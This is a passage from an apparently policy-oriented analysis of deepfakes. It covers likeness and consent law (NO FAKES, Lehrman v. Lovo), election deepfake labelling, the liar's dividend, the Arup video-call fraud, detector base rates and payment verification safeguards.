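The bill's removal system doesn't handle that difference well. After a valid notice, a site built around user uploads would have to remove the material and any later uploads with a matching digital fingerprint. If a news programme posted the same clip to show that it was fake, the software would match that copy too.

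Unlike the Take It Down Act, the bill gives the person who posted the material a way to object. They would have to sign a statement in front of a notary, give their contact details to the person who complained, and accept that a court could hear a claim against them. The platform could then restore the material after waiting at least 14 days. An anonymous satirist would have to reveal their identity to object, and a parody removed ten days before an election could not return until after the vote. The bill discourages false notices with damages of at least $25,000 for each one.

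The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's Act was in place by then, but New York's wider protection for dead performers came later, so a film studio could argue that the federal law had replaced it.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Liability under New York's law for living people already depended on consent, as two voice actors found when they sued Lovo, a synthetic narration company that had cloned their voices. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had each sold recordings to buyers who worked for Lovo through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. Lehrman received $1,200 after a buyer promised to use his recordings only for research. Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements.

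In 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo had been offering subscribers a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of the other actor's as "Sally Coleman". The actors sued, and in July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken (2025) decided which claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* could continue. At that stage he had to assume the actors' account was true.

| Claim | What it rested on | Result |
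|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The limits of the actors' consent | Survived |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Commercial use of a voice without written consent | Survived |
| New York consumer protection law | Deceiving subscribers about their rights to use the voices | Survived |
| Federal false association | Confusing the public about the actors' link with Lovo | Dismissed |
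| Federal false advertising | Deceiving customers about the product | Dismissed |
| Fraud | Deceiving the actors about the purpose of the recordings | Dismissed |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Copying it for promotion | Survived |
| Copyright in the recordings used for training | Copying them to train the software | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright in the clones' output | Imitating the recordings | Dismissed |

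Both claims based directly on consent survived. Three of the four based on deception failed, though not because the judge found that nobody had been misled.

The fraud claim failed partly because New York lets fraud victims recover only what they lost out of pocket, and Lovo had paid the actors the agreed price. The fraud claim also repeated the contract claim, since the actors alleged that Lovo lied by making a promise it never meant to keep.

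False association is a trademark claim, so the actors had to show that their voices, like a brand, identified the source of a recording. Oetken concluded that the voices were mainly the product. He worried that a wider rule would let an established actor sue a newcomer who sounded similar. The false advertising claim failed in part because Lovo had openly sold the voices as synthetic clones.

Neither that openness nor the invented names helped Lovo under the Civil Rights Law. Similarly, a label can defeat a claim that customers were misled about what they were buying, but it doesn't mean the actors gave permission.

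The surviving consumer claim involved both wrongs. Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices. This was misleading only because the actors hadn't given written consent, and anyone who used the voices commercially in New York without it risked a lawsuit. Lovo hadn't deceived the actors as customers, but they could bring the claim because they competed with Lovo for the same work.

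Copyright gave them little protection against imitation. American copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds, and anyone may legally make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. A clone that speaks new words in Lehrman's voice therefore doesn't infringe the copyright in his old recordings.

The Civil Rights Law covers only advertising and trade, so it would probably help the accountant against the maker of the savings app, but not against a neighbour who cloned his voice to amuse friends.

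### Fakes that the person approved

An AI impersonation can mislead its audience even when the person impersonated has agreed to it. In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, used an AI clone of his own voice to make recorded calls to residents in languages he does not speak, including Mandarin and Yiddish. He said people had stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. A sentence at the start of each call saying that the voice was AI-generated would have prevented this misunderstanding.

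Laws based on consent don't address this. The NO FAKES Act would not require labels on licensed replicas. A second New York law, from December 2025, makes advertisers disclose "synthetic performers", but it covers only invented figures whom viewers can't recognise as a real performer. An advertiser could therefore have to label an invented model but not a licensed clone of a famous one. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires professional users to label licensed clones too.

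An accurate label may still leave the audience with a false belief. Suppose a retired footballer licenses his voice to a company that sells knee supplements, and the clone says the pills got him running again. The company labels the advertisement "AI voice, used with permission." If he has never taken the pills, the advertisement is false, even though he agreed to the use of his voice and the label correctly describes how the advertisement was made. A Federal Trade Commission rule on fake testimonials may then apply.

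Consent can also be too broad to mean much, or merely nominal, as with the Lovo clones, which Rothman classes as deceptively authorised. The Senate bill would reduce this problem by requiring most licences for living adults to be in writing, last no more than ten years and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. These requirements would not apply to licences under a union agreement that covers digital replicas. A producer could also keep using a finished replica after the licence expired, as long as the use stayed within the licence's terms.

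### Election deepfakes and compulsory labels

Labels are a better remedy for deceiving voters than for misusing a likeness, but requiring them by law can restrict speech. California tried requiring them in 2024 with AB 2839, which banned realistic altered media that showed candidates doing or saying things they hadn't, if the content was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law allowed parody only with a notice that it had been manipulated. Candidates could publish deepfakes of themselves on a similar condition, since a candidate's own consent doesn't protect voters from deception.

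Christopher Kohls sued over the law the day the governor signed it. He had made a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He had labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk then shared it with his millions of followers without mentioning that it was parody.

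In August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* that California's AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and noted the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But he found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect elections. Almost anyone who received a deepfake covered by the law could sue, even if it had harmed nobody. The law also did not cover flattering fakes, although a fabricated video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child deceives voters as much as a hostile one does.

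The required notice would have filled the whole screen in many of the videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke." He held that even an accurate disclosure can be unconstitutional when the government compels it, because of the burden it imposes.

Some parody fools people. California had argued that a voter might think the Harris video was real, and Mendez agreed that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for authentic recordings. A small label would still leave some viewers fooled, but one that nobody could miss would spoil the work for everyone else. The EU lets evident satire carry its label in the end credits, even though some viewers will miss it. That seems the better compromise for satire, though it protects few viewers once somebody cuts off the credits.

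Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or one that let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. He also pointed to fact-checking and Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts. California's expert had replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. In the experiments with the fictional official's confession, a warning removed only part of the video's effect, which supports the claim that deepfakes are sticky but is equally a reason to expect less from compulsory labels.

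California appealed in September 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The appeal seems to concern AB 2655, a companion law that required platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez had struck down that law earlier in August. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting the challengers, says the decision under appeal rested on websites' immunity under Section 230. The ruling against compulsory parody labels rested on free speech, and the appeal appears to leave it in place.

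### The altered video of President Biden

Platforms can label content without facing the First Amendment limits that bind California. In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a Facebook video of President Biden. The original footage showed him placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, where she indicated, and kissing her cheek. Someone had looped the footage so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly, and added a caption calling him a paedophile.

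Meta had left the video up, and the Board agreed that Meta's rules allowed it. Those rules covered only video made or altered with AI that showed people saying words they had not said. This clip was edited without AI and misrepresented an action. The Board also considered the edit too obvious to mislead the average viewer.

The Oversight Board called Meta's policy on altered content incoherent and advised the company to cover audio as well as video, and actions as well as words, regardless of the tool used. Where altered content broke no other rule, the Board preferred labeling it as significantly altered over removing it.

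The advice fits the harm better than the old policy did, because viewers who believe a misleading edit are equally wrong whether or not AI made it. A watermark would not have helped, since no generator had produced the clip, and an "AI-generated" label would have been false. A label saying the clip was altered would not have addressed the caption's accusation.

Meta announced in April 2024 that it would label more content and stop removing videos solely because someone had manipulated them. Its first label was "Made with AI", which it applied partly based on signals in the files. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, and by July Meta had changed it to "AI info".

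### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Labeling real material as AI-generated embarrasses a photographer but helps a politician who wants to deny what a recording shows. As people learn that recordings can be fake, dismissing a real one becomes easier. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two leaked audio clips of him were fabrications. Independent experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged the second clip authentic but could not determine whether the first was. In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of objects falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had reportedly explained what it showed. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

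*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) used five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. Participants learned of a politician's scandal, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but it did not reliably help when they had seen a video. The data date from 2020 to 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now be easier to deny.

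A denial should carry less weight as more guilty people make one. Suppose that 25 percent of the damaging recordings in circulation are fake, that everyone shown in a fake denies it, and that half of those shown in real recordings also deny it. After a denial, the chance that the recording is real is

(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) = 60 percent

If every guilty politician also denied the recording, the chance that it is real would stay at 75 percent, and voters would learn nothing from the denial. The number of fakes would still help the politician, because if only 1 percent of such recordings were fake, voters could start from 99 percent.

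Watermarking fakes does little to help someone prove that a real recording is genuine, because a missing watermark is only weak evidence. They need positive evidence, such as the original file, a signed record from the camera, a witness, or a second recording from another angle. Such evidence existed when Trump claimed in August 2024 that a photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated, because thousands of people had been there and other cameras had filmed the crowd.

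Private conversations are harder to prove. A waiter who records a minister asking for a bribe may have the only recording. C2PA credentials from the waiter's phone could show that nobody had edited the file, but they might also help the minister identify him. The waiter could give the original to a journalist who checks the credentials and publishes a copy without them. Readers would then have to trust the journalist, as they did before such credentials existed.

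### Consent checks in voice and video products

The other wrong, use without permission, is easiest to prevent before anyone makes the fake. A company that clones voices or faces can ask for proof that the person agreed. In 2025 the American consumer group Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four, including Lovo, required only a ticked box or a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing existing audio through a computer's speaker.

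OpenAI built a stricter check into Sora, the video app it launched in September 2025. To let the app use their likeness, people recorded themselves moving their head and reading out random numbers, which made it harder to use an old recording. They could then choose whether only they, people they approved, or everyone could put them in videos, and could later withdraw permission or delete a video. OpenAI first called the feature "cameo" and renamed it after a trademark dispute with the company Cameo.

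Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detectors, said it got past the identity check within a day by using deepfakes of public figures. The app also let users depict historical figures, who could not record themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones, and let representatives of other recently dead people request the same. After the actor Bryan Cranston found that the app had reproduced his voice and likeness without his consent, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

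OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down Sora, so Sora's likeness feature is now mainly useful as a design for others to copy or improve. Someone who can't pass a check in one product can also use an open model that has no check.

Checking one person against one enrolment is much easier than searching for everyone who might object. Suppose that a voice-cloning service instead keeps a list of protected voices and blocks any upload that matches one. If each comparison has a false-match rate of *f* and the list contains *N* voices, the chance of wrongly blocking an unlisted user is roughly

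1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*

If each comparison has a false-match rate of one in a million, the chance of wrongly matching a voice to someone on the list is 0.1 percent with 1,000 celebrities listed and 9.5 percent with 100,000 people. A list can therefore protect the most imitated voices, but it would work badly for the whole population. It would also block people who naturally sound like someone famous, as the judge in the Lovo case feared trademark law might.

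Since October 2025, YouTube has let eligible creators submit identification and a video of their face, and has then shown them published videos that may contain an AI-made version of it. YouTube warned that the results could also include genuine clips of the creator. The creator decides whether each use was unauthorised and, if so, asks for its removal.

Even a perfect identity check would not have protected Lehrman and Sage. They made and willingly delivered the recordings themselves, so a live test would have confirmed that the voices were theirs. They had agreed to a limited use, and Lovo went beyond it. A better check would have the speaker read out the permitted uses, for example "this company may use my voice in radio tests and may not sell copies of it", and would keep that recording with the clone. The company's software could then block uses outside those terms, if the company chose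 to enforce them. The actors' strongest evidence against Lovo was a similar record in writing, the chat messages they exchanged on Fiverr before they sent the files.

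## Fraud by cloned voice and video

Likeness laws protect the person whose voice or face is copied, but in fraud the larger loss usually falls on whoever believes the copy. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The employee then sent about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to accounts that criminals controlled.

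### The Arup video call

The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, which does not name the firm, reports that the fraud began with an email. The sender posed as the chief financial officer at the UK head office and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024), which identified the firm as Arup, reported that the employee was suspicious at first. The meeting apparently settled those doubts.

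According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, four to six colleagues were supposed to attend the video conference. The supposed finance chief spent most of it giving instructions to move money, then left in a hurry. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) quotes the police as saying that everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation. The fraudsters had made the videos in advance from YouTube footage, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. They sent more instructions by instant message, and within a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with the company.

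The World Economic Forum (2025) called the payment "seemingly routine". Large companies sometimes make confidential payments for acquisitions, and a finance chief can order them. The same instructions would have harmed nobody if they had come from the real finance chief. The harm was provenance-defined because it depended on a false belief about who was speaking. Knowing that the video was synthetic would not always correct that belief, because real executives can also address their staff through AI avatars.

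If the meeting was a recording, any question that needed an answer would have exposed it. Calling the finance chief at the number in the company directory would have exposed a live fake too, and a rule that somebody outside the meeting had to approve payments to new accounts might also have done so. The police described no such step before the money left. Ferrara (2026) concluded in *The Generative AI Paradox* that a single convincing meeting can defeat a company's standard controls if the company implicitly relies on faces and voices for verification. The 15 payments averaged about $1.7 million, so a check after the first one could have saved roughly 93 percent of the money.

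A Hong Kong police inspector told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them. Senior people also fall for this trick. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reported that a chief executive transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the company's chairman on WhatsApp.

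### Losses in official figures

The best public figures on losses come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI had not previously published losses to AI-related scams, so there is no official trend yet. The table uses the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). "Business email compromise" is the FBI's category for frauds that redirect a company's payments, often by posing as an executive or supplier.

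| Type of fraud | All reported losses in 2025 | Reported as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
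| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The label "AI-related" covers invented dating-site profiles and chatbot-written emails as well as cloned voices. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

The AI column is almost certainly too low, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. The FBI draws the same conclusion about investment scams, where it thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The missing losses may be large. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. That is more than four times the AI-related business email losses in the FBI's figures for a whole year,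 though the comparison is loose because the alleged scheme ran for more than a year and a half and had victims outside the United States.

The $3.05 billion is not a measure of AI fraud either, since many people steal from companies using only a convincing email. If the victims who reported AI were right, the AI-assisted part of business email losses is between $30 million and $3.05 billion, and forecasts that give a precise figure are guesses.

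### Why fraud law needs no rule about AI

In a civil fraud case in most common-law countries, the victim has to prove that the defendant made a false statement about something material to the victim's decision, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and intended the victim to act on it. The victim also has to prove that they relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

The Arup call clearly meets all four elements of fraud. The caller's claim to be the company's finance chief was false, and it mattered because the employee would not have taken such orders from a stranger. The fraudsters knew the claim was false. The employee relied on it 15 times, and the company lost the money. None of the four elements depends on how someone makes the false statement, so it counts whether they use a forged letter, a skilled mimic or a voice clone.

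Criminal law often requires less. The US offence of wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money through materially false claims sent by electronic communication, and is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone believed the claims or lost money. If the father had recognised the clone and hung up, the caller could still have committed wire fraud.

Police and prosecutors have used these general offences against AI fraud from the start. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud, for allegedly using a face-swapping program and stolen identities to apply for HK$200,000 in online loans. The three defendants in the $129 million case face US charges of wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft, which adds a compulsory two years to a prison sentence. Finding suspects and bringing them to court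 is harder than identifying an offence to charge. All three defendants were arrested in Europe and were awaiting extradition when the charges became public, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

### What the robocall and impersonation rules add

US telephone law applies to some cloned-voice calls even when fraud would be hard to prove. In February 2024, shortly after robocalls imitated President Biden, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, such as emergencies, a caller who uses an artificial voice needs the recipient's prior consent. A recipient who did not consent can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, without showing that the call deceived anyone.

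The robocall law requires the father's consent to receive a call in an artificial voice, whereas likeness laws require the daughter's consent to the copying of her voice. Without the father's consent, the call would be unlawful even if it disclosed that the voice was AI-generated. The robocall law applies to telephone calls, so it probably would not have covered Arup's video meeting.

The 2024 ruling took effect immediately, but federal trial courts no longer have to follow it, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that they may interpret the Act for themselves. A court would still find it hard to explain why a cloned voice is not artificial. The agency also proposed a rule in 2024 requiring callers to disclose AI voices, but had not adopted it by the end of 2025. In its best-known penalty in this area, the agency fined the consultant behind the Biden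 calls $6 million under a different law, for disguising the number they came from.

The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a business or a government body, or as one of its officers. It covers impersonation using AI, though it doesn't mention AI. The rule is useful mainly because it lets the agency ask a court for refunds to victims and for civil penalties, with the same maximum per violation as under the Take It Down Act. It would cover a fake finance chief but not a fake daughter, because it doesn't apply to impersonating private individuals. A proposal to add them, published in February 2024, was still pending at the end of 2025. The gap matters less than it seems, because deceiving the father to get his money is already a crime.

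### Why filters and marks miss these calls

A company that sells voice cloning could run an output classifier on every script customers submit. The classifier would probably not flag "Please send the deposit today and keep this between us until the announcement," because real finance chiefs say such things, and so do actors in training videos about fraud. The sentence would be criminal because the speaker is not the finance chief, and the classifier can't detect that from the script.

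Classifiers detect fraud better when the subject of the script suggests it. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) describes how Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, moderates content when customers create it instead of leaving that to the platforms where they post it. Synthesia sorts content into obviously harmful, obviously harmless and a "gray zone", which includes some videos about cryptocurrency. A moderator has reason to question a video that promises to double viewers' money, but not one that asks someone to pay an invoice.

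A duty to mark AI output mostly binds honest providers, because a fraudster can use an open model that adds no watermark. The duty on professional users to label deepfakes helps even less, since a fraudster will not label his own. As with pictures, a missing watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a voice is genuine.

Marks from honest companies still have some value. TikTok and the dating app Bumble both told Leibowicz and Cardona's project that shared signals from generators would help them find synthetic content. Marks could expose a careless romance scammer who made his profile pictures with a mainstream product. They also push fraudsters away from services that keep records of their customers. But Leibowicz and Cardona accept that bad actors will ignore such guidance, and someone who expects to steal $25 million has a strong incentive to be careful.

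### People's ability to recognise a clone

The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) reports that people identify deepfakes correctly only 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The employee at Arup was therefore not unusually gullible.

Experiments on voices have produced similar results. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that listeners took an AI clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. In another 2025 study, Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that people judged 62 percent of real voices and 58 percent of cloned ones to be human.

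Those last two figures mean that a listener learns little from whether a voice sounds human. If it does, the odds that it is a clone are multiplied by 58/62, or about 0.94. If it sounds artificial, they are multiplied by 42/38, or about 1.1. A father who began with even odds that the caller was his daughter would end up about 48 percent sure that the voice was a clone if it sounded human, and about 53 percent sure if it sounded artificial.

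Experiments may even overstate how well people detect cloned voices, because participants know that some of the voices are fake and can concentrate on listening. The father has had no such warning, and he believes that his daughter is in danger. But he knows her voice far better than a participant knows a stranger's, and he can ask the caller questions. The experiments don't show whether he would do better or worse than the participants, but nobody should transfer money just because a voice sounds right.

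### Detectors outside the laboratory

Software can pick up traces that people miss, but it often performs much worse on real-world material than on its developers' test sets. The World Economic Forum puts the loss of accuracy at 45 to 50 percent, which matches the results of Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set that Nuria Chandra and colleagues released in March 2025. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024, in 52 languages.

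AUC measures how often a detector gives a fake a higher score than a genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, which left them little better than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better. The best one classified about 89 percent of the audio and 78 percent of the video correctly, but did not match expert forensic analysts. Retraining the open-source models on some of the new material also helped, which suggests that much of their error came from unfamiliarity with the newer fakes. The models have to be retrained whenever generators change, and generators have changed a great deal since 2024.

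A phone line compresses sound and removes some of the detail that a detector might use in a social media clip, but a long call gives the detector more speech to examine. A bank that is considering a detector should therefore test it on recordings of its own calls, including some with voices cloned by current software.

### One million calls

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if it screened every call. Suppose a phone company screens one million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice to commit fraud. Its detector catches 95 percent of the clones and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the genuine calls. It flags 95 clones and 19,998 genuine calls, so fewer than 0.5 percent of its alarms are correct.

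At these rates, someone who receives ten calls a day would get a false alarm about every five days and a real cloned-voice call about once every three years, so most people would learn to ignore the warnings long before one was correct.

The detector becomes more useful if the company runs it only on calls that ask for an unusual payment, such as one to a new account. If 2,000 of the million calls do so, including 80 of the 100 clones, the detector flags 76 clones and about 38 genuine calls, so roughly two-thirds of the flagged calls are clones.

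The software is equally accurate in both groups, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a call is a clone by the same factor, 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Among all calls, the alarm raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 210. Among the payment calls, the odds start at 80 to 1,920, or 1 to 24, and the alarm raises them to about 2 to 1.

The table also includes a weaker detector that correctly identifies 89 percent of clones and 89 percent of genuine calls, close to the best audio result on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

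| Calls screened | Clones caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Clones among them | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 95% | 2% | 20,093 | 95 | 0.5% |
| All 1,000,000 | 89% | 11% | 110,078 | 89 | 0.08% |
| 2,000 payment requests | 95% | 2% | 114 | 76 | 66% |
| 2,000 payment requests | 89% | 11% | 282 | 71 | 25% |

Restricting the detector means it misses the 20 clones that ask for something else, such as a password. In every row, the detector can also flag honest callers, because it estimates only whether a voice is synthetic, and some honest callers use synthetic voices. The chief executive who lost her voice would set off the alarm every time she phoned her own finance department. As more businesses use AI voices for ordinary calls, a correct finding that a voice is artificial will become weaker evidence of fraud.

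The absence of an alarm is also a poor reason to pay. In the third row, 4 of the 1,886 payment calls without an alarm are clones, or about 0.2 percent. If an employee sent $1.7 million, the average payment in the Arup case, after a call without an alarm, the expected loss would be about $3,600. Phoning a colleague to confirm takes a few minutes, so for payments of that size the employee should do it whether or not there is an alarm. The detector therefore adds almost nothing to the decision.

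### Checking who is speaking

Confirming a request through another channel checks whether the apparent sender made it. The employee hangs up and rings the finance chief on a number from the company's own records. This works equally well against a voice clone, a human mimic and a typed message, and it doesn't penalise an executive who has a good reason to use a synthetic voice.

The number has to come from somewhere the caller can't influence. In the $129 million case, the accused allegedly anticipated that employees would want confirmation. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a fake chief executive would first ask for help with a confidential transaction. The employee was then told to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were supposedly handling it. Other members of the group played the lawyers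 and gave the payment instructions. An employee who spoke to them may have felt careful for having checked with a second person.

Calling back can fail too. Criminals sometimes persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number to their own device, which is called SIM swapping. The FBI received 971 complaints about it in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise, so calling back on a known number still removes most of the risk. The executive may also be unreachable, such as on a flight, in which case the payment has to wait and the company will occasionally lose a deal.

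A second approver helps only if that person judges the request separately. Suppose two employees would each recognise a fraud half the time. If they check independently, only a quarter of frauds get past both, but if they watch the same convincing meeting, close to half might. This could have happened at Arup, where police said the fraudsters had told other employees to attend as well. The defendants in the American case seem to have understood the value of isolating a victim, since one of them allegedly kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

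Companies should require both checks for payments above a set amount. If calling back is optional, an employee who does it implies that the boss might be an impostor, and the fraudster creates urgency to prevent that. If the call is required, the employee isn't accusing anyone, and a real executive has no reason to take offence.

Hong Kong's government also suggests testing a caller during a video meeting by asking them to turn their head or to answer a question only they could answer. Either test would have exposed the Arup recording. The head turn is less reliable against software that swaps faces live, and deepfakes have already beaten the identity check OpenAI built into Sora, which required head movements. The question is a better test if the answer isn't in somebody's emails. A family can also agree on a secret word for emergencies, or the father can hang up and ring his daughter.

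Cryptography can automate part of this work. Since 2021, large US phone companies have had to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks, using standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's company attaches a signed statement of whether it knows the customer and whether the customer may use the number displayed. If the signature is valid and the statement confirms both, that is good evidence that a call showing the daughter's number came from her line. The signature doesn't identify who is holding the phone, however, and a fraudster posing as the daughter can call from his own number with a valid signature and say she has lost her phone.

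Signing the payment instruction gives stronger protection than signing the call. The finance chief approves the exact amount and account in the company's payment system, using a key stored on a personal device. Employees can then follow a simple rule that nothing said in a meeting authorises a payment. A thief would have to get the device or trick the finance chief into approving the payment. The Singapore case shows that a top executive can be tricked, so a large payment should also need a second signature.

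These methods depend on an existing relationship, with a known number to ring or a key already on file. They offer much less protection against fake endorsements in investment scams, which account for about 71 percent of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. A viewer who sees a famous investor recommend a trading app can't ring him to ask, and even a real endorsement would not make the app honest. Looking up the company in the financial regulator's register before paying would help her more. The platform that sold the advertisement can also verify who paid for it, whether or not the face in it is real.
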